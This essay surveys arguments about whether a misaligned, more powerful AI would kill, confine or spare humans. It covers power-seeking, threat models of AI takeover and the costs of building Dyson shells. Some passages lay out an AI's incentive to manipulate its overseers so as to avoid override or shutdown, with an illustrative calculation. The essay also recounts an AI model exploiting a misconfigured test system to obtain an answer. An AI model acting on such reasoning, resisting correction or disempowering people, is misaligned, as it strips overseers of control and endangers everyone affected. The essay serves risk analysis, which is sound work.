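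He proves that an agent is more likely than not to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. If the better position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even take some risk to get there.

Survival roughly fits this pattern. A living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and it can do other things too. Free information also fits, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. I. J. Good, who also wrote about the ultraintelligent machine, is known for a theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent of this kind. Tarsney is less sure about money, energy and computing power, since few resources help with every goal.

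Most real choices give an agent some abilities at the expense of others, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example, simplified here to four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can pick one outcome and make it three times as likely as each of the rest. An easy-to-please agent is happy with any outcome except one, and a hard-to-please agent is happy with only one. The table gives each agent's chance of being happy.

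| Agent | If it can rule out an outcome | If it can favour an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please should choose the power to rule out an outcome, while an agent that is hard to please should choose the power to favour an outcome. If we don't know which kind of agent an AI is, instrumental convergence doesn't help us predict its choice.

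The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position would be better for an agent, whatever its goal. Tarsney doubts that anyone could have absolute power, but getting close to it would be nearly as attractive. Most agents that could do so would be tempted unless they already had very good prospects or seeking power had serious downsides. He thinks the thesis may be of little use for predicting what AIs will do in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power and the attempt is risky.

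So an AI's restraint while it is weak is poor evidence of what it would do if it could take over. But Tarsney's result doesn't imply that an AI with near-absolute power would harm anyone. It might use the power to help people, or need very little of it because its goals are modest. It might also dislike seeking power for its own sake. Tarsney says he is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, partly because it isn't clear how hard it will be to give AIs good goals.

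One agent's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept whatever toppings any of the others suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way. An AI and humanity would have to compete in the same way if people were able and willing to stop the AI from getting what it wanted.

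### The incentive against human override

Clark argues that people's ability to stop an AI gives it an incentive to make human override less likely. Suppose an AI needs time to reach its goal, and people might change the goal or switch the AI off first. If that would set the goal back, the AI can expect to achieve less, so a lower chance of override would be valuable to it, other things being equal. This argument applies directly to each goal of this kind, so it doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random or depend on how many other goals would favour staying on. It also doesn't depend on Gallow finding a general bias towards survival, since a goal that takes time already gives the AI a reason to keep running.

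The argument applies only to an AI that treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect people to correct that goal or its own mistakes. A paperclip machine that often broke its own equipment and expected its overseers to notice could lose more than it gained by disabling them. The argument also assumes that the AI can rank any two outcomes. Clark notes that a leading proposal for keeping AIs willing to shut down, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, deliberately gives them incomplete preferences, so that they don't rank some outcomes against each other.

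If an AI's goal depends on human welfare, wiping out humanity would defeat its purpose. But Clark argues that it might still prevent people from ever using their override. It could look after everyone while manipulating the few officials and engineers who could switch it off. If it counted only the harm to those few people, that harm would be tiny beside the welfare of billions. If it considered it bad for everyone to live under a system they couldn't control, the harm would grow with the population and might be enough to deter it.

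Clark concedes that if we know an incentive's direction but not its size, we have "an incentive, not a prediction". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody interferes, but only 40 if humans override it. A 5 per cent chance of override lowers its expected total by 3 units. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would gain it 2.4 units, which would be worthwhile if manipulating its overseers used up 1 unit but not if it used up 5. People who noticed the attempt might also become more likely to use the override. If the AI behaved so well that the chance of override was only 0.1 per cent, manipulation could gain it at most 0.06 units, and it would probably do better to leave its overseers alone.

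## The different ways humans could be in the way

Clark's argument is about people who might switch an AI off or change its goal, but people could also be in the way of an AI they posed no threat to. In the obstacle argument, people are an obstacle to an AI if leaving them alive, free and unharmed would set back its goals. *The Problem*, a summary of the case made by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. People blocking the slope would be the same kind of obstacle to that AI as a wall. The comparison conveys the lack of malice, but people, unlike walls, can switch an AI off and need land for food. People might be a threat to the AI, competitors for resources, raw material, or bystanders to something it was doing for another reason.

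### Threats, competitors, raw material and bystanders

People can threaten an AI if they are able to switch it off, change its goal, damage its hardware or build a rival. The AI will treat them as a threat only if it believes they might try and could succeed, and if it wants something that would be harder to get if they did. It doesn't have to want anything they own. Even Russell's coffee robot has this reason to worry about people until it has delivered the coffee.

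People are competitors if they use land, energy or materials that the AI could use instead. The AI would take these only if it had a goal that more resources would advance and believed that taking them was worth the trouble. MIRI points out that air, sunlight, water and food all have other uses. The AI might also want things that people produce, such as zinc in an example from *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025). It could then have a reason to keep people working and trade with them.

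The motive to use human bodies as raw material is weak, because eight billion people weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI could harvest both the biosphere and the Sun, and would harvest living things if that yielded more energy than it used. He recalled, without redoing the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that falls on it as sunlight in a day. The gain would come only once, but one commenter noted that the AI could burn what was there and then put up solar panels. Most of the fuel would be plants, so this is a better reason to clear forests than to collect people.

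Bystanders die because of something the AI does for another reason. The AI gains nothing from their deaths and needs no beliefs about them. It only has to pursue a goal with large side effects and not care enough to prevent them. MIRI suggests that waste products and heat from self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Commenting on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he found a climate ruined by rapid industrial growth much more plausible than Soares's example, in which the AI encloses the Sun and the Earth freezes.

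Killing people is only one possible response, and how well it would serve the AI depends on why they are in the way.

| People are | Killing them | Confining them | Deceiving them | Ignoring them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | Ends the threat if the attack succeeds | Works if they can't reach switches, weapons or chip factories | Works until they find out | Leaves the AI exposed |
| Competitors | Frees everything they use | Frees most of it, though they still need food and energy | Works if they can be talked into giving things up | Leaves them with what they use |
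| Raw material | Makes their bodies available | Only stores the material | Gains nothing by itself | Gives up a small amount of material |
| Bystanders | Gains nothing | Could protect them, at some cost to the AI | Useful only if they would otherwise interfere | Costs the AI nothing and may kill them |

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that an AI with only a slight desire to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people confined to a shelter. Bystanders are in danger because the AI ignores them, so the hope that an AI "would not bother with us" is reassuring only if what it does instead is harmless to people nearby.

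### Whether people could build a rival

Soares's other reason for expecting an indifferent AI to kill us is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Humanity alone might stand no chance against the first, but a second could threaten it. He thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to make all its infrastructure robust to whatever they built next, or to monitor them while they tried to subvert the monitoring.

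In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI would not control when a rival appeared. If another laboratory might finish one next month, a young AI might have to act before it was ready. They apply the same reasoning to a group of AIs that had agreed to divide the available resources, since each newcomer would shrink the existing members' shares.

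A commenter on Soares's post doubted that human-built rivals would matter for long. The commenter argued that a superintelligence would be much better than people at building the next superintelligences, so it would have more reason to worry about whether its own successors shared its goals. It would need to fear only a rival that improved faster than it did, and people would be unlikely to build one without an existing superintelligence's help. Someone replied that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. The first commenter answered that human-built rivals would remain a problem only if intelligence had a ceiling high enough to allow superintelligence but low enough to keep the first superintelligence from getting far ahead.

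Suppose that two AIs each double their abilities every month, and the second starts a year late. The second is always twelve doublings behind, or about 4,000 times weaker, unless there is a ceiling on their abilities. Then it catches up a year after the first AI reaches the ceiling. The commenter is right that a ceiling makes a large difference, but a weaker rival could still do damage. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some attacks may always take a lot of resources to defend against, in which case even a very powerful AI would prefer that nobody could launch one.

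An AI that wanted to prevent rivals would not have to kill everyone. Other commenters suggested that it could seize the specialized chips or destroy human technology, since eight billion people without technology would not build a superintelligence any time soon. The commenter who suggested destroying technology conceded that most people depend on a global supply chain and might die without it. Taking only the chips would be much less deadly.

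The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Soares that policing people would take few resources. An advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent police to each human, and running them would take little energy compared with what a human body needs to stay alive. So an AI with enough resources to feed people would also have enough to police them. The police would be far cleverer than the people they watched and would use the same technology as the rest of the AI's society, which would make it harder for clever people to outwit the monitoring, as Soares imagines them doing.

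Shulman's reply seems strong for an AI that has already won and has robots everywhere. It offers little reassurance about an AI that has just escaped from a data centre and has no police to assign. Even where the reply works, people would survive but be disempowered, living under permanent guard.

### Christiano's ranking of the reasons

Christiano thought that Soares had concentrated on one of the less likely reasons for an AI to kill people. He considered four:

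1. Powerful AIs at war with one another might have to develop quickly, or take resources from humans, in order to win.
2. Weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover, by carrying out threats or because they had no other way to make sure that humans were not a danger.
3. An AI might have particular preferences that conflict with human survival.
4. An AI that did not care about people at all might kill them incidentally while gathering resources.

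He called war between AIs the most likely reason and indifference the least likely, and did not rank the two in between.

War ranks first because it makes short delays matter more. An AI with no rivals could pause its factories while people moved to safety and lose almost nothing in the long run. If it were fighting a near equal, a delay of a couple of days might decide which of them got most of the resources. The people who died would be competitors or bystanders, and the AI might not fear them at all. Christiano regarded the danger from weak AIs as basically the same point, because things that hardly matter to a secure AI can be crucial to one in a conflict.

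The preferences he had in mind include wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, being unwilling to delay colonizing space, and not liking humans very much. Redwood Research suggests that an AI could end up caring about people in some distorted way because they feature so prominently in its training. It considers an active wish to kill them unlikely but not negligible. The obstacle argument doesn't cover an AI that wanted people dead as an end in itself, because such an AI would be hostile.

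Soares replied that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He thought he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage, after which it would have nobody left to fight. He also protested that his post was only meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. That defence is fair, but it means the post can't show that indifference is the main danger.

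Rivalry among many AIs would not necessarily protect people. One commenter pointed out that the colonial powers constantly fought one another while conquering everyone else. Another thought AIs could agree to divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

### Ants, horses, cattle and gorillas

Writers on both sides of the debate compare humans facing AI with animals facing humans. Builders who pour concrete over an ants' nest have nothing against the ants, which are just bystanders. MIRI makes the same comparison with crabgrass on a construction site. Katja Grace (2023) argues that the comparison fails because we can't talk to ants. If we could tell a colony that leaving the house would earn it a plate of honey in the garden, we would often do that instead of killing it. An AI could talk to us, so it could warn people to get off a building site. The warning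 would help a lot if the site was a valley, but very little if the waste heat was going to affect the whole planet. Ants as a group have also survived us, partly because killing every one would take too much effort.

Horses are an example of competition for resources. According to MIRI, once people had cars, they stopped "trading" with horses and turned surplus animals into glue, and the remaining horses depended on human affection. A horse that does no work still eats, so keeping it costs money. But owners already controlled what horses ate and whether they bred, and could reduce their numbers just by no longer paying for their upkeep. People grow their own food, so an AI would have to take over the farms, or the land and energy they depend on, before we were in the same position as the horses.

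We keep a great many cattle as raw material. Soares thinks we do so because we aren't yet skilled enough to rearrange their parts into something more useful to us, and that their numbers might collapse if we learned to culture meat in laboratories. Cattle show that a species can be useful enough to keep in large numbers without being free. But the comparison fits humans badly, because a farmer needs a living cow to turn grass into beef, and an AI that wanted carbon or energy wouldn't need a living person in the same way.

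Gorillas are stronger than we are, yet their survival depends largely on what people decide to do with their forests. MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* attributes human dominance to our skill at reasoning, planning and science, which rests on a relatively small set of adaptations separating us from chimpanzees. So a modest-looking difference in intelligence can lead to a large difference in power. Like the horses, gorillas are mainly competitors, since farms and mines take the land they live on.

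None of these animals is much of a threat to human control. Gorillas did not build us, can't switch us off and won't create a rival to us if we leave them alone. The comparisons therefore fit an AI that is already secure reasonably well, but they leave out the main reason a less powerful AI might attack. Conflicts between human groups are closer to that case.

### How the reasons change as an AI grows stronger

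A weak AI runs on hardware that people own, so they can switch it off, and it can do little to stop them. An attack would probably fail and prompt them to shut it down, so the AI would usually do better to cooperate or hide its aims, unless it expects to be shut down anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the result as a security dilemma in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI expects that they may try to shut it down. Both might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

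The AIs in this position might not be superintelligent. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and would then have the advantage if they acted together. Redwood Research expects a takeover by less powerful AIs to kill a higher share of people, because those AIs would be less confident that they could win without killing. Failed attempts could also kill many people. But an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to limit the deaths.

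As an AI grows much stronger, it has less to fear from people, but its factories, power stations and mines may cover far more of the planet. Matthew Barnett finds hope in the reduced threat, arguing that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, cites Barnett's argument but is more pessimistic, because people can't bargain with an AI they are unable to hurt.

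Mohseni's model divides a fixed stock of resources between humans and an AI. Suppose the AI's technology makes resources ten times as productive when people use them, so that people need only a tenth of the stock to live as well as they did before AI. The AI needs nothing from people and places no value on their welfare. It would accept an agreement that left them more than a tenth only if it would lose more than a tenth of its potential output in a conflict. If people could destroy a fifth of that output, such an agreement would be possible. If its potential output then grew a hundredfold while people could do only the same amount of damage, it would lose a five-hundredth of its output in a conflict. The AI would no longer accept those terms, and people could end up worse off than before AI even without a war.

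When people are a threat to an AI, it has a reason to attack them and also a reason to make concessions to them. The risk of attack may be highest when the AI is strong enough to win but not yet strong enough to ignore the threat. The danger to people who are competitors or bystanders keeps growing with the AI's industry, unless the AI moves that industry elsewhere or takes care to protect them from it.

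### What leaving would solve

The departure view mostly addresses competition for resources. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues, much as Moravec and Švedić do, that AI would prefer space and has no reason to compete with us for the Earth. If that is right, it would also ease the raw-material and bystander problems, since an AI that builds its factories in the asteroid belt is not heating up the Earth. The article allows that the Earth has two attractions for an AI, humans and the materials they extract for it.

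An AI that preferred asteroids to Earth would still have reason to fear people who could switch it off before it launched anything. Leaving would not remove the threat of a rival either, because the people left behind would still have chip factories and know how to build another superintelligence, which might want the same asteroids. If the AI feared this, it could leave guards or take the chips away before it went, but then it would not have left us alone. The departure view therefore holds only if the AI is too far ahead to worry about anything we could build.

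### Gans's objection

In October 2026, Fair Observer published Cashmore's *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* The economist Joshua Gans had asked the same question in 2023, in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*. He assumes that a superintelligence does emerge, but argues that killing us would not necessarily be easy, so it would need a good reason. The usual reason given is that we threaten it. Gans doubts that we could, and thinks we would be more dangerous if it went to war with us. People know what wiping out lesser species would involve, he writes, "which is why we still have mosquitoes". There are also far more resources off the Earth than on it, so a superintelligence would gain little by killing us.

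Gans's argument is persuasive about a deliberate campaign by an AI that is already secure. It is weaker for the earlier stage, when people can still switch it off and waiting is risky for the AI. MIRI's account of infrastructure also answers the objection that an AI would need a motive to kill people. An AI with only a reason to build could still wipe humans out as a side effect of using local resources, even if it were too powerful to see them as threats. The comparison with mosquitoes gives Gans little support here, because people have accidentally wiped out many other species, as Schmidhuber conceded.

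Gans has a better argument about uncertainty. A patient superintelligence might not yet know what it would need from the Earth, so it would be sensible to keep its options open by not damaging the planet. This gives the AI a reason to be careful about side effects if it thinks that intact ecosystems or living people might prove useful and that it couldn't store or recreate what it needed from them. But the AI could be careful in this way without leaving people in charge. Gans himself says that it might use other means of control, and that we probably wouldn't notice.

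He also thinks a superintelligence would face its own alignment problem, since an upgraded version of itself might compete with it. It might therefore improve itself slowly or stop altogether. Thompson notes a related argument in a 2018 paper by Gans, that a paperclip maximizer might not try to seize all resources because it could not control the AIs it would have to send to get them. This caution could give people more time to respond, but it is hard to reconcile with Gans's claim that we would be no threat, because an AI that avoided improving itself would stay longer at a level that a human-built rival could reach, and would have more reason to stop people from building one.

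## What it would cost an AI to leave Earth alone

Gans and Schmidhuber point out that space holds far more resources than Earth, and conclude that a superintelligence would have little reason to take ours. In September 2024 Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument by calculating how much an AI would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight. The amount is tiny, but he and his critics draw opposite conclusions from it.

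### The price of Earth's sunlight

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might build a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure around a star that would collect far more of its light than any planet receives. The physicist Freeman Dyson credited the idea to the science fiction writer Olaf Stapledon, according to *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022). *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that a real shell would probably be a swarm of separate satellites, perhaps at many different distances from the star.

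To find Earth's share of the sunlight, imagine a sphere centred on the Sun with Earth on its surface. Its radius is the distance from Earth to the Sun, about 149.6 million kilometres, and sunlight spreads evenly over it. Earth blocks as much light as a flat disc with Earth's own radius, about 6,371 kilometres. The area of the disc is πr² and the area of the sphere is 4πR², so Earth's share is

r² ÷ 4R² = 6,371² ÷ (4 × 149,600,000²) ≈ 0.00000000045

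or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that owned a complete shell would give up that fraction of its income by leaving Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would send you the money.

An AI would give up far less energy by keeping people alive than by leaving Earth as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries roughly 200,000 times as much power. On Arnault's scale, 800 gigawatts would cost about a thirtieth of a cent. Crops store perhaps one per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, so feeding people this way would raise the cost to only a few cents.

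$77 may be too low a price for keeping Earth's climate as it is, because a Dyson shell gives off waste heat. Peters (2025) found in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that life on Earth could persist only if a shell of solar panels lay beyond Earth's orbit. Even there, a complete swarm would warm Earth by 140 degrees Celsius, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters also describes a partial shell, a little over twice as far from the Sun as Earth is, that would warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. It would need nearly twice the Moon's mass in silicon and would turn only 4 per cent of the Sun's power into electricity, so an AI that stopped there for Earth's sake would be giving up most of the Sun's power. It might give up less by pointing its radiators away from Earth or building a heat shield, but leaving a hole in the shell would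 not be enough.

We couldn't rely on light leaking from an inefficient swarm, either. If the satellites followed random orbits, they would often shade one another, and even a swarm with three times the area of the sphere would let about 5 per cent of the light escape. That is roughly 100 million times Earth's share, but it would leak out in all directions, so a planet outside the swarm would receive only a twentieth of its usual sunlight and would freeze. To save Earth, the AI would have to keep a gap in the swarm lined up with Earth as it moved around the Sun.

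### Why a small cost can be decisive or trivial

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that gains nothing by sparing Earth has no reason to give up even 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income. Christiano had already drawn the opposite lesson from similar numbers in his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most human societies would spend much more than that on many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Almost any preference about humans would outweigh stakes this low, though he adds that this is equally true of a slight preference for people to die.

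Yudkowsky and Christiano can both be right, depending on how much an AI values Earth's survival. Suppose it values everything it could do with the Sun's output at 1. It will spare Earth's sunlight if it values Earth's survival at more than 0.00000000045, the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. An indifferent AI values Earth's survival at zero, so it takes the light, as Yudkowsky expects. An AI that values it at one millionth would spare Earth even if that meant giving up 2,000 times as much sunlight, as Christiano expects. They disagree about whether an AI would care even slightly about Earth, which we can't determine from astronomy.

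Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault has attracted some unnecessary criticism. One reader pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity. Another said that he refuses to send you $77 because he would then have to send it to everyone, whereas humanity needs only one Earth. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that Arnault spends money on what he wants, and that having a lot of it doesn't make him want any particular thing. If Arnault gave $77 each to randomly chosen causes, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, probably without reaching yours.

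A large universe makes sparing Earth easier for an AI that values extra resources less as it gets more, or one that divides its resources among several aims and sets aside a small share for us, but not for an AI that values every watt equally. We expect rich people to be casual about $77 because an extra $77 does so little for them. But a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible gets as many from its last watt as from its first, so Earth's sunlight is worth just as much to it when it owns a billion stars as when it owns one.

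### Using Earth and space together

Soares points out that an AI could harvest Earth as well as the Sun and the asteroids, although people who expect it to go elsewhere often ask why it would bother with Earth when the others have so much more to offer. Similarly, mining companies dig in Australia even though most of the world's metal is elsewhere, and they open mines in other countries at the same time.

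An AI that is still growing can also use nearby resources sooner than distant ones. *On Eating the Sun*, an online essay, points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. Matter in other galaxies would be out of reach for a very long time. The essay predicts that some advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun's mass and energy into computers and other machines within 10,000 years. If several AIs are competing, each will try to take the Sun first. A single AI, or a group that cooperates, might be more careful about decisions it can't reverse, but the essay predicts that it would use the Sun too, because it could later convert the machines into something else.

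An AI could explore nearby stars without dismantling anything we need. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calculates that a probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy. That implies a probe of about 10 kilograms, and the world's power stations generate that much electricity in under twenty seconds. A civilization that launched one probe a year for 10,000 years could reach each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. But because the probes need so little energy, launching them would hardly compete with whatever else the AI was doing on Earth, and it wouldn't need to choose between the two.

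### The cost of waiting

In Redwood Research's notes on deaths from a takeover, Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt argue that an AI that spared people would lose more from delay than from giving up Earth's sunlight. They think it couldn't build its early industry as fast as possible while keeping Earth habitable.

To keep Earth habitable, an AI would have to limit the heat its industry releases here. Suppose that industry starts at about 18 trillion watts, which is what humanity uses now, and doubles its energy use every month with power from nuclear reactors on Earth. After seven months it would release more than 1 per cent as much heat as the planet receives from the Sun, enough to warm Earth by most of a degree. After a little over thirteen months it would release as much heat as the Sun supplies, and Earth would warm by roughly 50 degrees. To keep people alive outdoors, the AI would have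 to move its industry into space before then, even if staying on Earth was quicker. If the move set its growth back by a month, everything it built afterwards would come a month later.

A month's delay matters at all because the universe is expanding. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains that nothing we send out today, even at the speed of light, could ever reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away, because the space in between is expanding too fast. More galaxies pass beyond this limit over time, so an expedition that leaves later can reach fewer of them. But the loss is slow. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts it at about one part in five billion each year.

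| What the AI gives up | Fraction lost | The same fraction of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that would reach Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output | $77 |
| Power for eight billion human bodies | 2 parts in a million billion of the Sun's output | 0.04 cents |
| One month of expansion | 1.7 parts in 100 billion of everything it could ever reach | $3 |
| One year of expansion | 2 parts in 10 billion of everything it could ever reach | $34 |

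The AI would lose more from delay than from leaving Earth its sunlight, because delay reduces everything it could ever reach, while the sunlight comes from a single star. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI by closer to a month than a year, and that people who expect AI to advance as suddenly as Yudkowsky and Soares do should think in terms of hours or days. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually get. Ord's rate supports this estimate, since at that rate even a year's delay would lose the AI only a fifth of a billionth. Greenblatt adds that scanning people's brains and running them as software might take more like a trillionth. An AI that cared about us just enough to give up a trillionth of its resources might therefore save our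 minds, in some sense, and still destroy Earth.

These fractions are reassuring only if the AI values human survival as a share of its total resources. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that instead loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion points by killing everyone and gain only 1,000 by using the Sun, so it would leave the Sun alone. The commenter expected it to slow its industry for our sake as well. But if it could eventually use a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, it would lose about 1.7 trillion points by waiting a month. That is some 200 times what it would lose by killing us, so it would refuse to wait. An AI that reserved a billionth of its resources for human survival would accept the delay, which is why Greenblatt says that the outcome depends on exactly what the AI's preferences are.

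An AI would give up so little by sparing people that small risks also become important. At Ord's rate, avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would be worth about five years of delay. If an AI thought people had even that small a chance of ruining its plans, the threat would matter much more to it than the month it would save by letting them die. Christiano answers that a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the danger from humans well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Like Shulman's point about policing, this applies only once the AI has won.

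### When slight concern would not be enough

Greenblatt describes three situations in which an AI might care a little about people and still let them die through industrial growth. In one, the AI is impatient. If it valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it wanted by nearly 1 per cent, about 500 million times the loss that Ord's rate implies. But an AI that wants results soon also has less to gain from a takeover that takes years, so it may prefer to make a deal with people.

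AIs might also be racing one another and unable to agree to slow down, as in the wars between AIs that Christiano worries about. If two equally strong AIs have industries that double every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people, its industry ends up half the size of its rival's. Its share of their combined industry falls from half to a third. Both would be better off with an agreement to protect Earth, if each could check that the other was keeping it.

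Finally, an AI might neglect such a tiny priority, as people and organizations often do. Someone might prefer that a beetle in another country survived, and be willing to pay a cent for it, but never find out how. Greenblatt considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely in an AI, partly because an AI planning a vast industrial expansion might handle small details better than we do.

An AI that built a complete Dyson shell would harm us even if it simply ignored us, because the shell would collect the sunlight that would otherwise reach Earth. The AI would have to make an extra effort to avoid this.

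### AIs that want little

All of this assumes an AI that can always use more resources. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that even an agent that consistently maximizes something might be easy to satisfy or might care only about the near future. Neither kind of AI would need other galaxies, and the easily satisfied one wouldn't even need the Sun. But an AI that cared only about the near future might not wait a month for our sake.

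Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He argues that OpenAI would count this as a failure and build another AI, and that if OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on. Similarly, some people stop working once they have a million dollars, but that doesn't prevent others from becoming billionaires. He adds that the pressure to build more ambitious AIs comes from customers, because tasks such as curing cancer require a system that doesn't give up easily. His example of such a system is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. During a hacking test, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured part of the testing system and used it to start a new copy of the program that gave it the answer.

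The replacement argument is strong against the departure view, because an AI that leaves stops earning money for its developers, but it is weaker against modest AIs in general. An AI can work hard at a task and want nothing more when it finishes, and customers might prefer that. The model in Yudkowsky's example was persistent in trying to obtain one answer, which is little evidence about whether it would have had any use for a galaxy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers should consider giving AIs the unintended things they want when doing so takes few resources, provided that this doesn't make the AIs less useful or more ambitious and that the AIs haven't been caught behaving dangerously. An AI on these terms might stay at work for years without its developers seeing any reason to replace it.

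One ambitious desire could spoil the arrangement, however. Yudkowsky expects training to leave an AI with a jumble of desires, and if even one of them can always absorb more energy, the AI will always want more. Redwood Research similarly acknowledges that an AI whose modest wants are satisfied can devote all its attention to disempowering its developers, if it also wants that, just as well-fed citizens who hate their government have more time to organize a rebellion.

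People could also choose not to build a replacement. It would be alarming if a superintelligence disappeared, and governments might ban further attempts. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. His argument therefore describes what companies have an incentive to do if nobody stops them, but doesn't show that they will succeed.

He and Soares also doubt that a modest AI would keep the world safe from ambitious ones. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another part of the online companion to their book, describes a very lazy person who could create a hard-working servant. Creating the servant might be the laziest thing to do. Similarly, a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any good-enough plan instead of looking for the best one, might accept a plan to build an AI that does look for the best one. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they conclude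 that such agents "aren't a stable equilibrium", because one might also remove its own laziness if that were easy.

A satisficer could create a tireless successor, but it wouldn't necessarily do so. If hundreds of plans are good enough, the definition of a satisficer gives it no reason to pick that one. It may also have a reason to avoid that plan, because a successor with unlimited ambitions could take the resources the satisficer depends on. An AI that wanted its solar panel to last for a thousand years would be foolish to create something that wanted to cover the woods in data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence might know how to make its successor obedient. But an obedient successor would also be pursuing a modest goal, and might do little damage.

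Modest goals can also be dangerous because an AI may want very little but want to be very sure of getting it. Suppose it will accept any plan that gives it at least a 99 per cent chance of keeping its solar panel. If people have a 40 per cent chance of finding and dismantling the panel, hiding in the woods isn't good enough. Moving to an asteroid might be, and so might disarming humanity. If both were, its goal would give it no reason to prefer the asteroid. An AI that would settle for a 50 per cent chance could stay in the woods, so the certainty an AI demands may matter more than the power it wants.

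More fundamentally, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that restraint is hard to build. They think a mind that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than one that pushes a little, stops, and takes care not to create anything that would push harder. They predict that training an AI to be lazy would produce a superficial habit, which would disappear as the AI became capable enough to cure cancer. They base this prediction on earlier research but offer no proof. A developer would have to show that an AI's restraint lasted as the AI grew more capable and extended to any AIs it built.

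Greenblatt argues that even if most AIs disliked rapid growth, a few that wanted it could expand on their own unless the others reached an agreement with them or fought them.

### What is left of the departure view

An advanced AI probably could leave Earth, since probes need little energy once there are factories to build them. Many AIs would also want to send machines into space, because most resources are there. These are the best-supported parts of the departure view. An AI that cared slightly about people might leave without harming anyone if it was patient, secure and free of close rivals. An AI with modest needs might do the same if people didn't threaten those needs. An AI that was indifferent to people and wanted to grow quickly probably would not leave harmlessly.

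An AI that always wants more would leave something behind to compete with us, unless it had some reason to spare Earth. Even if it left nothing behind, a later AI might stay, unless developers stopped building replacements or the departing AI prevented them from doing so, which would mean it hadn't left us alone.

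## Reasons a powerful AI might have to spare people

A secure AI would give up so little by sparing people that even a weak reason could be enough. It might care about us very slightly, gain from trading with us, or have agreements with us that it would be worse off breaking. Someone could accept that AIs will have the wrong goals and still expect people to survive for one of these reasons.

### How common slight concern might be

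Christiano made the best-known case that an AI might care slightly about people in a long exchange with Soares. By "kindness" he means the share of its resources an agent would spend helping existing weaker agents get what they want. Liking only the look of cows doesn't count, because someone who did could replace them with prettier cow-shaped objects. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on kindness, and he took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he finds it strange to be that confident that AIs will be a million times less kind.

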